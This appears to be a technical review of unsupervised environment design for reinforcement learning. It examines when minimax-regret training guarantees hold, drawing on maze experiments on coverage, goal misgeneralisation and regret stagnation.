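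Learnability, however, suits only tasks with clear successes and failures and little randomness, as Rutherford and colleagues acknowledge, and the key mazes show that it can miss skills that few levels demand. Regret also did well where researchers could calculate it, in the "perfect regret" experiment and in the mazes of Monette and colleagues. A developer who can compute the best return, or bound it closely, therefore has good reason to use regret and keep the R* + 2δ guarantee. Without that information, PVL, MaxMC and MNA offer no more of a guarantee than learnability does, so developers have to choose among them by how well the resulting students perform.

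## What remains if the teacher cannot propose every level?

The guarantee covers a level because the teacher would gain by switching to it if the student's regret there were above R*. If the teacher can propose only the levels in a smaller set C, the same proof gives

max over θ in C of Regret_θ(π) = R*_C

where R*_C is the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve on C. This is at most R*, because removing levels never makes the student's problem harder. Outside C, however, equilibrium puts no limit on regret.

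A level can be missing from C because the designer's parameters cannot describe it, because a learned generator cannot build it or never finds it, or because a random generator has not drawn it yet.

### Levels that the parameters cannot describe

Θ contains only the settings that the designer left free. In the hopping-robot experiment of Dennis and colleagues, the teacher chose extra torques for the robot's joints, but the tests varied mass and friction. The theorem did not cover those tests, even for a student at exact equilibrium. More training cannot extend the guarantee to them, because only the designer can add parameters. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that listing every relevant edge case may be impossible.

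### Levels that a learned generator does not find

Dennis and colleagues tried two ways for PAIRED's generator to build a maze. In one, it placed one object at a time, choosing a tile for the student, then the goal, then each of up to 50 walls. In the other, it went through all 169 tiles in order and put the student, the goal, a wall or nothing on each. The tile-by-tile generator could build more mazes because it had no limit of 50 walls. Yet the mazes its students solved had an average path of only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the object-by-object generator. They report no error bars, but the difference is large.

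They suspect that an untrained tile-by-tile generator produces so many impossible mazes that the agents learn nothing and the generator gets no regret signal to improve from. The number of walls is unlikely to be the reason. If an untrained generator chooses its four actions about equally often, it puts walls on about 42 tiles, while 50 random placements fill about 43 because some land on the same tile.

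The positions of the start and goal differ much more. Whenever the tile-by-tile generator places the student or the goal again, it moves that object to the current tile. With random actions, both end up in the bottom row about 95% of the time, roughly four tiles apart. Early training would therefore contain few long routes even if most of the mazes were solvable.

Mead and colleagues also found that a generator that built the whole maze in advance did much worse than every other method they tested. They attribute this mainly to a lack of variety in its mazes. Their generator, DEGen, builds each maze as the student explores it, so it can receive a reward soon after each choice and makes no choices about parts the student never visits. The student's random movements also add variety.

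DEGen helped most in large mazes with a key and a locked door. When Mead and colleagues enlarged the training grids from 13×13 to 17×17 and 21×21, all the methods they compared did worse on the test mazes, but DEGen did substantially better than PLR and ACCEL. DEGen requires a known link between the level's parameters and what the student sees, which is simple in a grid but harder to establish in a 3D game or for a real robot.

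The original guarantee also requires the teacher to choose the level without knowing what the student will do in that episode. A generator that builds the maze during the episode can violate this requirement. In the T-mazes, it could wait for the student to turn and then put the goal on the other side. Every policy, including the coin toss, would then have a regret of 2, so a student that always turned left would gain nothing by changing. That student would be at equilibrium with a worst-case regret of 2 on the two fixed mazes, although R* is 1.

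### Levels that a random generator has not drawn

The equilibrium result of Jiang and colleagues for PLR⊥ covers every level in Θ, but the algorithm replays levels from a buffer of limited size, which a random generator fills. If the generator draws a particular level with probability q, the chance that it appears at least once in n draws is

1 − (1 − q)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−qn)

| Probability per draw | Chance of appearing in 10 million draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
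|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | over 99.9% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 63% | 30 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 10% | 300 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1% | 3 billion |

Even a level that appears must still score highly enough to enter the buffer.

There are more than 10^40 possible mazes, so most are far rarer than any in the table. The student needs examples of each skill rather than every possible maze, so the calculation matters most for whole classes of levels, such as the mazes that require a key.

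Replay can work well when useful levels are merely uncommon. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) paired grid levels with instructions such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". When they drew the two independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable, because many instructions mentioned objects that the level lacked. Students trained by domain randomisation solved almost nothing, while PLR⊥ and ACCEL did well. A thousand random pairs still contain about 27 solvable ones, so a replay method can find them. When the instructions could mention only objects in the level, 83.4% of pairs were solvable. Domain randomisation then matched PLR⊥ and ACCEL, which improved by only about 1 to 3%.

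ACCEL can also reach rare levels by editing ones it has already found. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested a version that started from single rooms with one object and a one-step instruction. Edits alone produced problems complex enough that, on the hand-designed tests, the final students matched those trained with the other replay methods. The researchers normally made 7 to 10 edits at a time, and performance fell by about 15% with three and about 40% with one.

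A likely reason is that some useful changes require several edits at once. Adding "open the red door" to the instruction makes the problem unsolvable until another edit adds a red door. The half-finished problem has zero regret, so a method that keeps only high-regret problems would discard it.

Edits can also be unable to reach part of the level space. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied students that may learn an unintended goal, and divided levels by whether that goal requires different behaviour from the intended one. None of their edits could turn one type of level into the other. If the buffer held only levels where both goals require the same behaviour, ACCEL could get the other type only from a random draw.

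A developer who can calculate true regret can still obtain a statistical guarantee. Suppose they stop training, draw n new random levels from the generator, and find none with regret above r. They can then be 95% confident that the probability of drawing a level with regret above r is at most about 3/n. This guarantee depends on how often the generator draws each level. Even after 10 million draws, a level with a one-in-a-billion chance of being drawn could still have any amount of regret.

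### When does the guarantee extend to unseen levels?

A worst-case guarantee can extend beyond C if similar levels have similar returns. Suppose every level in Θ lies within a distance η of some level in C, and that the student's return and the best possible return each change by at most L per unit of distance. For a level θ′ outside C and its nearest level θ in C,

U*_θ′ ≤ U*_θ + Lη

U_θ′(π) ≥ U_θ(π) − Lη

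Subtracting the second line from the first gives

Regret_θ′(π) ≤ Regret_θ(π) + 2Lη ≤ R*_C + 2Lη

Since R*_C is at most R*, the student's worst-case regret over all of Θ is at most R* + 2Lη.

Suppose a robot pushes boxes across a floor whose friction ranges from 0 to 1, and returns change by at most 0.5 per unit of friction. Ten evenly spaced levels, from 0.05 to 0.95, put every possible friction within 0.05 of a level, so regret at any friction is at most 0.05 higher than at the nearest level. The number of levels needed grows quickly with the number of parameters. With six such parameters, and distance measured as the largest difference in any one parameter, the same spacing requires a million levels.

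In mazes the bound is useless, because moving one wall can close the only route to the goal. If that lowers the best return from 0.91 to 0, and distance counts moved walls, L is at least 0.91. The bound then allows regret to rise by 1.82 when one wall moves, although regret in these mazes cannot exceed 1. The dangerous moves are those that open a route, because a student with zero regret in a sealed maze may fail once the maze becomes solvable.

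Replacing the distance measure with either of two existing measures of level novelty would not restore the bound in mazes. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025), which argues for choosing training levels partly by their novelty, describes both measures. POET compares the parameters that define the levels, while DIPLR compares where agents go in them. Both could spread training over more of the level space, but moving one wall barely changes the parameters, and a student that never leaves the first room follows the same paths whether or not the rest of the maze is solvable.

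### When adding levels weakens the guarantee

Enlarging the level space to address these gaps can raise R*. Suppose moss in the T-mazes always grows on the side with the goal. A student that follows the moss has zero regret, so R* is 0. If a developer adds mazes where moss grows on the opposite side, the student can no longer tell which way to go. The minimax-regret student follows the moss half the time, and R* rises to 1. Its average return in the original mazes falls from 1 to 0, even if it never meets a reversed maze after training.

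*DRED* (Garcin, Doran et al., 2024) studies a larger task with this structure. A student navigates a grid in which moss is more common near the goal and lava is more common far from it. Stepping into lava ends the episode. The student sees only the tiles around it, so it does best by heading for moss and away from lava. The simulator can also create levels where the moss is misleading or unrelated to the goal.

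Their method, DRED, starts with 512 levels from the target distribution and generates more like them:

1. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each level into a short code and reconstructs it, learns from the 512 levels.
2. The system picks pairs of these levels, blends their codes and decodes the results into new levels.
3. The student attempts the new levels without learning from them. A level can enter the buffer only if the student solves it at least once and it scores highly enough.
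4. The student trains on levels from the buffer. At first it sees only the original 512, and the generated levels gradually enter the mix.

The table shows the percentage of test levels solved, with standard deviations across runs. The edge cases have unfamiliar layouts and much less moss, and half of them also have more lava. The large levels are 45×45 grids, with nine times the area of the training levels.

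| Method | Had the 512 target levels | 2,048 held-out levels | 448 edge cases | 216 large levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRED | Yes | 95 ± 1 | 87 ± 6 | 46 ± 7 |
| DRED with random edits instead of the autoencoder | Yes | 89 ± 6 | 80 ± 14 | 34 ± 10 |
| PLR on the 512 levels only | Yes | 79 ± 3 | 45 ± 12 | 10 ± 5 |
| ACCEL, starting from the 512 levels | Yes | 57 ± 20 | 41 ± 22 | 13 ± 14 |
| Domain randomisation | No | 49 ± 26 | 46 ± 25 | 16 ± 13 |
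| ACCEL | No | 36 ± 19 | 31 ± 19 | 6 ± 7 |
| PLR⊥ | No | 29 ± 8 | 19 ± 6 | 2 ± 3 |

Garcin and colleagues report five runs per method in their results tables, although they mention three for each baseline in an appendix. The last three methods were at a disadvantage because they had no examples of the target levels. Students trained by ACCEL and PLR⊥ generally did well on the levels their own methods selected, which suggests that they had learned a different task.

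ACCEL solved only 57% of the held-out levels even when it started from the 512 example levels. DRED with random edits solved 89%, and it differs from this version of ACCEL only in introducing new levels more gradually. Most of DRED's advantage over ACCEL therefore seems to come from keeping the target levels prominent early in training. It is less certain that the autoencoder improves DRED further, because the solve rates of the two DRED versions do not differ significantly.

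In exchange, DRED gives up the minimax-regret guarantee. It scores levels by how poorly the value function predicts the student's return, so even an equilibrium would not bound regret on the generated levels. The developer also needs a representative sample of target levels, and the student learns to rely on whatever patterns that sample contains. If moss sometimes grows far from the goal after deployment, a student trained this way may follow it in the wrong direction. A developer who can't rule out such levels has to include them in training and accept a higher R*.

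## Do trained students show the promised robustness?

The guarantee concerns the level where the student's regret is highest, so success on a few hand-drawn mazes is only weak evidence for it. A real test requires searching for the levels with the highest regret, or at least for kinds of level so rare in training that ignoring them would barely hurt the student's training performance.

### Success on hand-drawn mazes

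The best-known results on hand-drawn mazes come from PAIRED. Dennis and colleagues trained five students per method on grids of 13×13 free tiles and gave each student 10 attempts at each of several unfamiliar mazes. All the methods did well when only the number of walls changed, although the return-minimising teacher's students lagged in one such test. Success rates diverged in mazes with long, winding routes. The table gives the rates for the two hardest mazes.

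| Method | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Return-minimising teacher | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomisation | 0% | 0% |

This was a large advantage in 2020, but the sample was small. The 18% was nine successes in 50 attempts by only five students.

These success rates are hard to use as evidence for or against the guarantee. Students that fail 60% of their attempts at Labyrinth have an average regret of at least 60% of the best return there, because no attempt can earn more than the best return. This would contradict the theorem only if R* were lower than that regret, Labyrinth were in the level space and training had reached equilibrium. We can't tell from the success rates whether any of these conditions holds.

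Later students did much better on mazes of this type. In the 2021 experiments of Jiang and colleagues, even domain randomisation was enough to achieve this when students trained on mazes with up to 50 walls. The scores are not directly comparable with PAIRED's because the tests and training settings differed. Still, domain randomisation has no worst-case guarantee, so students evidently don't need one to solve such mazes. More recent comparisons have used harder tests, such as the worst few percent of random levels and the key-and-door mazes of Mead and colleagues.

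### When a student learns the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues came closer to testing the guarantee in 2025 by studying how students behave on one kind of rare level. In their main example, a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner of the maze. The student might learn to go to the cheese or to the corner, and both habits earn the same reward when the cheese is in the corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, a student that learned to go to the corner navigates there competently but misses the cheese. This failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for an unintended goal, is called goal misgeneralisation.

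Here the cheese is the true goal and the corner is a proxy goal. The theory sorts levels by whether they can expose the difference:

- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Training on it never discourages the student from pursuing the proxy.
- A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true return more than C below the best possible.

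A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing. So is any maze with the cheese walled off, because every policy earns zero there. Most other mazes are distinguishing. The constant C sets how badly the student has to do for the difference to count. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), an earlier definition of goal misgeneralisation by Langosco and colleagues (2022) required low reward but did not formally define how low.

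### Why average return can miss rare levels

Ordinary training maximises average return over a fixed distribution of levels, but it always stops slightly short of the maximum. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a share α of the training levels is C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is at most ε, some policy is within ε of the best average return in training but pursues the proxy goal on every level, falling more than C short of the best possible return on every distinguishing one. The proof is that such a policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α.

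For example, suppose 1 level in 10,000 is distinguishing and training stops within 0.01 of the best average return. A student that fails every distinguishing level loses at most 0.0001 on average, a hundredth of the permitted shortfall, so the developer would see an almost perfect score. But the same student could earn nothing if every level after deployment had the cheese somewhere else.

Their second theorem applies to a student whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, R*. If ε is 0.01, the student's regret is at most R* + 0.01 on every level, including the one in 10,000. The theorem assumes that the student can see the whole level, so a single policy can be best on every level and R* is zero. The student's regret is then at most 0.01 on every level, and its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible under any mixture of levels in Θ after deployment.

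However, the two theorems apply the same ε to different goals. Coming within 0.01 of the best average return is much easier than coming within 0.01 of the best return on every level, and neither theorem shows that training can achieve the harder goal. A regret-maximising teacher changes the mix of levels. If a share w of its levels is distinguishing, and the student's average return on that mix is within ε of the best, then the student's average regret on the distinguishing levels is at most ε/w. With ε at 0.01, this bound is 100 when w is 1 in 10,000, which is too large to rule anything out, but it is 0.1 when w is one tenth and 0.02 when w is one half. A student that ignores the cheese has its highest regret on the distinguishing levels, so the teacher gains by raising w.

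Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that, conversely, a policy within ε of the best average return under *every* distribution over levels must have worst-case regret within ε of the minimum. Other training methods might find such a policy, but a developer who wants protection against every possible shift needs an approximate minimax-regret policy.

A teacher that minimises return gives no such protection. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried one in the cheese mazes, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the levels the teacher stored for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. The students did poorly even on ordinary levels, probably because they rarely received a reward.

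### What the theorem assumes

The developer does not have to know the proxy goal or which levels would expose it, but Θ must contain such levels and the reward must be correct on them. The second condition may be harder to meet in practice, because when writing the reward, the developer may not have considered levels rare enough for the student to ignore. If the reward function mistakenly rewarded reaching an empty corner, a student that went there would have little or no regret, and the teacher would have no incentive to propose the level.

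The assumption that the student sees the whole level also matters. For students with limited observations, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker version, in which the student's average return after deployment is within ε + g of the best that any such student could achieve. The extra term is

g = R* − min over π of G(π, Λ_deploy)

where Λ_deploy is the distribution of levels after deployment. It is the difference between the irreducible regret of the whole game and the irreducible regret of the levels that the student actually meets.

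Suppose a developer adds the two T-mazes to the cheese task, with a reward of 1 for the correct turn and 0 for the wrong one, so R* is 0.5. If the student sees everything it needs on the levels it meets after deployment, those levels have zero irreducible regret and g is 0.5. The student could then walk to the empty corner on half its attempts at every ordinary distinguishing maze and still satisfy minimax regret. Adding the two ambiguous mazes therefore removes most of the protection on all the others. The paper points to Beukman and colleagues' refinement of minimax regret as a remedy.

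### Three tasks with rare levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three tasks on 13×13 grids, based on earlier tasks in which Langosco and colleagues had observed goal misgeneralisation. Each episode lasts at most 128 steps, and the student sees the entire grid.

| Task | True goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
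| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Both on one tile | Placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The mouse needs one key per chest, so collecting every key makes sense when there are few keys and many chests, but wastes time when there are ten keys and three chests. Levels are sorted only approximately, particularly in this task, where the best route depends on the layout.

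The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in the random generator from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0% and 100%. They compared domain randomisation with PLR⊥, which trains only on replayed levels, and with ACCEL, which also edits them. They ran both replay methods with two versions of the regret score. One estimated regret as the highest return ever achieved on the level minus the student's current average. The other used the exact best return, which they found with a shortest-path search in the cheese tasks and by comparing 21,600 possible orders for collecting the keys and opening the chests in Keys and Chests.

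After training, each student attempted 256 levels from the distinguishing generator. The results are averages over eight training runs per setting for Cheese in the Corner, three for Cheese on a Dish and five for Keys and Chests.

Students trained with domain randomisation pursued the proxy goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. The students that failed in the two cheese environments still did well on ordinary levels and reliably reached the corner or the dish on distinguishing levels, so they had learned to navigate, but to the wrong goal.

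The regret-based methods needed fewer distinguishing levels in most cases. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them produced students that pursued the cheese when 1% of the generator's levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to 1 in 100,000. Consistent with the theory, the teachers proposed distinguishing levels more often than the random generator did, except in Keys and Chests with estimated regret.

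The regret-based methods took nearly twice as long to run for the same amount of training data because they also have to score levels. Extra computation does not seem to explain their advantage, at least in Cheese on a Dish, where the researchers extended domain randomisation from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. With 1 distinguishing level in 1,000, the students trained with domain randomisation gradually stopped pursuing the dish. When distinguishing levels were rarer, these students still did worse than most regret-based students had done after 200 million steps.

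These tasks have an advantage over PAIRED's mazes as tests of the guarantee. Because the student sees everything, R* is zero, so a poor average on the distinguishing levels proves that a student is not minimax-regret. In the two cheese tasks, low regret also means that the student usually reaches the cheese when the maze is solvable. With a discount factor of 0.999 and at most 128 steps, reaching the cheese always gives a return of at least 0.88, so a student with a worst-case regret of 0.01 could fail at most about 1% of its attempts at any solvable maze.

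A good average is weaker evidence, because a student can have one and still always fail on some levels. To find such levels, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one student from each training setting on a single maze with the cheese in 122 different positions. Students trained with more advanced methods, or on mixtures with more distinguishing levels, generally found the cheese in more positions. Students from some settings had blind spots, positions where they did badly despite doing well elsewhere in the maze. Each blind spot is a level with high regret, so these students had not reached the minimax value, even when their averages were good.

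### Where regret-based training still failed

Every method failed once distinguishing levels became rare enough, although ACCEL with exact regret failed only when the generator produced none. The theorem has no such threshold. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute the failures to how the teachers find levels, since PLR⊥ cannot replay a level it has never drawn. If each of the 256 parallel simulations starts with a new level, their reported settings imply that PLR⊥ draws roughly 3 million random levels during 200 million steps of training. If 1 in 100,000 levels were distinguishing, it would draw only about 30 of them, and its buffer holds 4,096 levels.

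In the main experiments, ACCEL could turn one distinguishing level into many because its edits left the cheese in place, so an edited copy of a distinguishing level was usually distinguishing too. When the researchers changed the edits so that each copy was distinguishing only as often as a random level, ACCEL did worse. When they let the edits put the cheese anywhere, ACCEL filled its buffer with distinguishing levels even though the generator never produced one. That success depended on an edit that happened to change the relevant feature, the cheese's position. In a task with an unknown proxy goal, the developer would not know which edits to include.

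The other serious failure was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation. The estimate relies on the best return the student has achieved so far. On levels with ten chests, a student can do well partly by chance. On levels with three, it seldom does, so the estimated best return stays too low and the level appears to have little regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility worsened the failure by letting it follow a misleading score further than PLR⊥ could. ACCEL did not have this problem with exact regret, which suggests that the cause was the estimate rather than the minimax-regret objective.

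In a further experiment outside the theorem's scope, the researchers restricted the cheese to a small square around the corner during training, then tested the students with the cheese anywhere in the maze. The regret-based methods still learned to find the cheese in some cases, whereas domain randomisation did poorly for every size of square. The students that succeeded outside the square did so because of how their networks generalised.

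### Which goal does a student learn by default?

The theorem about average return shows that a nearly optimal student *may* pursue the proxy goal. Whether it does so depends on what is easy for the network to learn, as the experiments with the dish show. The student's observation is a stack of grids, with the cheese marked in one of them. When the dish also appeared in only one grid, all the methods, including domain randomisation, were fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Repeating the dish in more grids made domain randomisation much more likely to produce students that pursued it, but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The main experiments used six copies of the dish, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose deliberately to produce a clearer failure. Domain randomisation's poor results there therefore reflect an observation designed to mislead the student, and a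 developer should not expect the same thresholds elsewhere.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied these default preferences more systematically. They trained 108 agents to reach an object with a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, in 8×8 mazes with no other objects. Some agents then trained again with a different target. Brown and Young then tested the agents in mazes with two objects, often unfamiliar ones, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

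Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and these scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would favour in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, so the choices were far from random. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the new target lacked. Brown and Young trained only one agent per sequence and used one type of network, so the preference for shape may not carry over to other designs.

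Brown and Young did not use a regret-maximising teacher, and such a teacher could not have corrected these preferences if it were restricted to their single-object mazes. An agent that heads for anything red and an agent that heads for any cross both go straight to a lone red cross, so both have zero regret in every such maze. To separate them, the developer would have to add mazes containing both a red ring and a black cross to the level space, and decide which object should earn the reward.

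## Why can learning stop while the student still fails solvable levels?

Even if the teacher can propose every level, measures regret exactly and reaches equilibrium with the student, the student may still fail levels that it could easily have learned. Learning stops because the teacher proposes only levels whose regret the student cannot reduce further. Beukman and colleagues call this problem *regret stagnation*.

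### How two T-mazes crowd out the rest

The example adds ordinary mazes to the two T-mazes. Reaching the goal of an ordinary maze gives a reward of at most 0.9, and failing gives 0. The T-mazes still give a reward of 1 or −1. The student still can't tell the two T-mazes apart, but it can tell a T-maze from an ordinary maze. We also assume that a single policy can be optimal on all the ordinary mazes.

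The student's regrets in the two T-mazes always add up to 2, so only a fair coin toss keeps both down to 1. R* is therefore still 1, whatever the student does in the ordinary mazes.

| Student | Regret, goal on the left | Regret, goal on the right | Highest regret on ordinary mazes | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always turns left, solves every ordinary maze | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Tosses a coin, fails every ordinary maze | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
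| Tosses a coin, solves every ordinary maze | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both coin-tossing students have minimax-regret policies. The minimax-regret rule even ranks the student that fails every ordinary maze above the one that solves them all but always turns left.

The student that fails every ordinary maze is in equilibrium with a teacher that proposes each T-maze half the time. The student can't improve, because either turn earns 0 on average. The teacher can't gain either, since switching to an ordinary maze would lower its payoff from 1 to at most 0.9. The student therefore never trains on ordinary mazes and keeps failing them.

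Beukman and colleagues describe the problem in two parts:

- The game is indifferent to which minimax-regret policy the student ends up with.
- At equilibrium, the student does not improve on levels outside the teacher's support.

Either part alone would do less harm. If the student kept practising ordinary mazes, it would learn to solve them even though the game didn't require it to. If the game ranked the third student above the second, training could not settle on the second.

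One T-maze always has a regret of at least 1, so a teacher that always proposed the highest-regret level would never choose an ordinary maze, even for an untrained student. Learning on ordinary mazes would then never start, which is worse than stopping partway. Practical teachers start from random levels and shift gradually towards the T-mazes, so their students get some practice first.

### When does stagnation occur?

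For learning to stop this way, three conditions must hold. First, some regret must be irreducible, meaning that no single policy can remove it from all levels at once. Second, the student must be able to distinguish other levels from the ones that cause this regret. Third, those other levels must have lower regret that the student could still reduce.

*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* shows that a choice between two actions causes irreducible regret whenever each action has some chance of being strictly better than the other, however small the difference. A large level space will often contain such a choice, so the amount of regret it causes is what matters.

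When one policy is optimal on every level, R* is zero, so a student at equilibrium has nothing left to learn and stagnation can't happen.

The second condition distinguishes levels where the student could improve at no loss elsewhere from levels where it faces a trade-off. If an ordinary maze looked exactly like a T-maze, the student could not change its behaviour in one without changing it in the other, so improving in the ordinary maze might raise its worst-case regret.

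The third condition depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose the reward for solving an ordinary maze were 1.5 instead of 0.9. A student that failed all the ordinary mazes would have a regret of 1.5, so the teacher would propose them, but the guarantee would be satisfied once regret fell to 1, when the student solved only a third of its attempts. If the reward for ordinary mazes were 0.9 and the T-maze rewards were 0.1 or −0.1, R* would be 0.1, and the student would have to solve at least 89% of its attempts at any ordinary maze with the full 0.9 reward. Multiplying all the rewards on a level by a positive number does not change the best policy for that level, but it can change how much the student has to learn on other levels.

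### Regret and room for improvement

Researchers often treat regret as a measure of what the student can still learn. Samvelyan describes it as an agent's learning potential, highest on levels that are challenging but solvable. The T-mazes are a counterexample. Beukman and colleagues compare the student's regret with the lowest regret it could achieve: 1 and 1 in the T-mazes, 0.9 and 0 in the ordinary ones. The student can therefore improve by 0 in the T-mazes and by 0.9 in the ordinary mazes. (They label this difference "learnability", but it is not the p(1 − p) score of the same name.)

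An identity from Abdel Sadek and colleagues makes the distinction precise. Write U_Λ(π) for the student's average return over levels drawn from Λ. Then

G(π, Λ) = [ max over π′ of U_Λ(π′) − U_Λ(π) ] + min over π′ of G(π′, Λ)

The bracket is the shortfall that further training on Λ could remove, and the last term is the irreducible regret of Λ. For the student that tosses a coin and fails every ordinary maze, the terms are:

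| Levels proposed | Expected regret | Removable shortfall | Irreducible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both T-mazes equally often | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the T-maze with the goal on the left | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only an ordinary maze that pays 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Rewarding the teacher for the removable shortfall instead of regret doesn't fix the problem. The teacher could propose only the left-hand T-maze, where the student can gain 1 by always turning left, and switch to the other T-maze once the student has learned to do so. In any game of this kind, the teacher's best payoff is the same under either reward, because the shortfall on a single level equals the regret, and no mixture of levels has a larger shortfall than the highest regret within it.

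Learnability scores have a similar weakness. Rutherford and colleagues score each level by p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate. If the student chooses at random in the T-mazes, each T-maze gets the maximum score of 0.25, while every ordinary maze that the student always fails gets zero. Practice in one T-maze makes the student better there but equally worse in the other, and a score computed from one level at a time doesn't account for that loss.

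### Does it happen outside designed examples?

Beukman and colleagues say they designed their experiments to produce irreducible regret. They also say stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, and they give two reasons for this.

In some benchmarks, a single policy can do well on all the levels. This is roughly true of the standard grid mazes. Some regret is irreducible because the student has to search for the goal, but it was only 0.07 to 0.25 in the forked mazes worked out earlier. A student that always fails a short maze has a regret of about 0.9 on it, so the teacher still gains by proposing that maze.

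The other reason is that existing methods measure regret imperfectly. This is plausible for PAIRED, whose antagonist sees no more than the student does. Over an equal mix of T-mazes the antagonist also averages 0, so the measured regret is 0. But the scores used in replay methods would favour the T-mazes even more strongly than true regret does. For a coin-tossing student, a one-step T-maze is like the earlier level whose reward depended on a coin, so PVL and MaxMC both score it highly. Both give 0 to an ordinary maze that the student has never solved and expects to fail.

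Papers from 2025 differ in their views of regret but provide little direct evidence on stagnation. Monette and colleagues cite stagnation as one reason to look for scores other than regret, but they don't measure it. They attribute it to randomness or limited observations, and give the example of a level where returns lie between 0 and 1 but cannot rise above 0.7, which leaves a regret of 0.3. That figure is correct if the limit comes from what the student can't see, but if chance alone imposes it, the best policy for that level also averages 0.7, so true regret is zero.

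*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) trained agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. This task naturally creates irreducible regret because an agent can't know at the start how its partner will behave. Training on regret still gave the second-best average performance, behind a similar method based on return. The paper suggests that regret may have come second because the best possible return was only roughly estimated, and that both methods may have worked like a curriculum. The good average makes severe stagnation unlikely in that task, although the agents could still have neglected some partners.

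Beukman and colleagues expect the problem to matter more as measures of regret improve and researchers apply these methods to more complex environments. That seems right, since such environments often contain hidden information. But it is still a prediction, and a developer whose students already do well on every level doesn't need to solve the problem.

### Simple remedies

One remedy is the entropy bonus of Monette and colleagues, which makes the teacher spread its choices in proportion to exp(Regret/α). Suppose its list holds the two T-mazes and 3,998 ordinary mazes that each pay 0.9, and α is 0.032, as in their mazes. If the student tosses a coin in the T-mazes and does equally well in all the ordinary ones, the teacher's choices are:

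| Student's success rate on ordinary mazes | Chance that the teacher proposes an ordinary maze |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 25% | 7% |
| 50% | 1 in 15,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 19 billion |

In theory this solves the problem, because every level keeps a positive probability and a student that plays an exact best response must master them all. In practice the ordinary mazes almost disappear from training while the student still fails half of them. Raising α to 0.1 would keep them at about 8% of training even after the student had mastered them, but it would also raise α log N, the limit on how far the student's worst-case regret can exceed the minimum, from 0.27 to 0.83. The bonus may also fail to produce enough variety when the teacher is a learned generator. Mead and colleagues note that earlier work reduced this problem with high entropy coefficients, but they still saw too little variety in the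 levels.

A slower teacher takes longer to abandon the ordinary mazes, so the student gets more practice before they disappear. The equilibria don't change, so the exact guarantee still holds, but the stagnation remains. Once the ordinary mazes have gone, the student may also forget them, and the teacher has no incentive to bring them back while their regret stays below 1. Slowing the teacher also conflicts with the convergence theorem of Monette and colleagues, which requires the teacher to learn much faster than the student. Beukman and colleagues accept that stronger entropy bonuses or slower teachers could improve performance, but argue that training would remain inefficient wherever regret differs from what the student can learn.

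Another option is to revisit neglected levels. *Frontier Learning* (2026), a method for training language models to reason, adds a staleness term to its regret-style score so that every level in the buffer comes up periodically. This helps only if the buffer still contains the levels the student needs. In the T-maze experiment of Beukman and colleagues, half of all random levels were T-mazes. Their boundaries were randomly generated, so they counted as different levels in the buffer even though they played identically. A buffer can fill up with such copies, and revisiting the oldest level then only produces another T-maze.

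Mixing in random levels is the most reliable of these remedies because the ordinary mazes never disappear from training. In the T-maze example, it need not raise the student's worst-case regret. If the random levels include more T-mazes with the goal on the left, a teacher that controls at least half of training can propose more with the goal on the right. The student then still sees both equally often and gains nothing by abandoning the coin toss. In other games, the student's worst-case regret can rise, up to the limit of R*/p, where p is the replay probability.

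Random levels restore good average performance, but that average can hide failures on rare levels. Suppose random levels make up 20% of training and 1 in 10,000 of them requires a key. Then only 1 training level in 50,000 is a random maze that requires a key, and if the regret from failing it is below R*, the teacher won't propose any more. Beukman and colleagues find a related gap in SAMPLR, a 2022 method that corrects for the difference between the teacher's mix of levels and their true frequencies. SAMPLR assumes that the teacher's levels cover every level that can really occur, but at equilibrium the teacher may propose only T-mazes.

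## How does Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret choose among minimax-regret policies?

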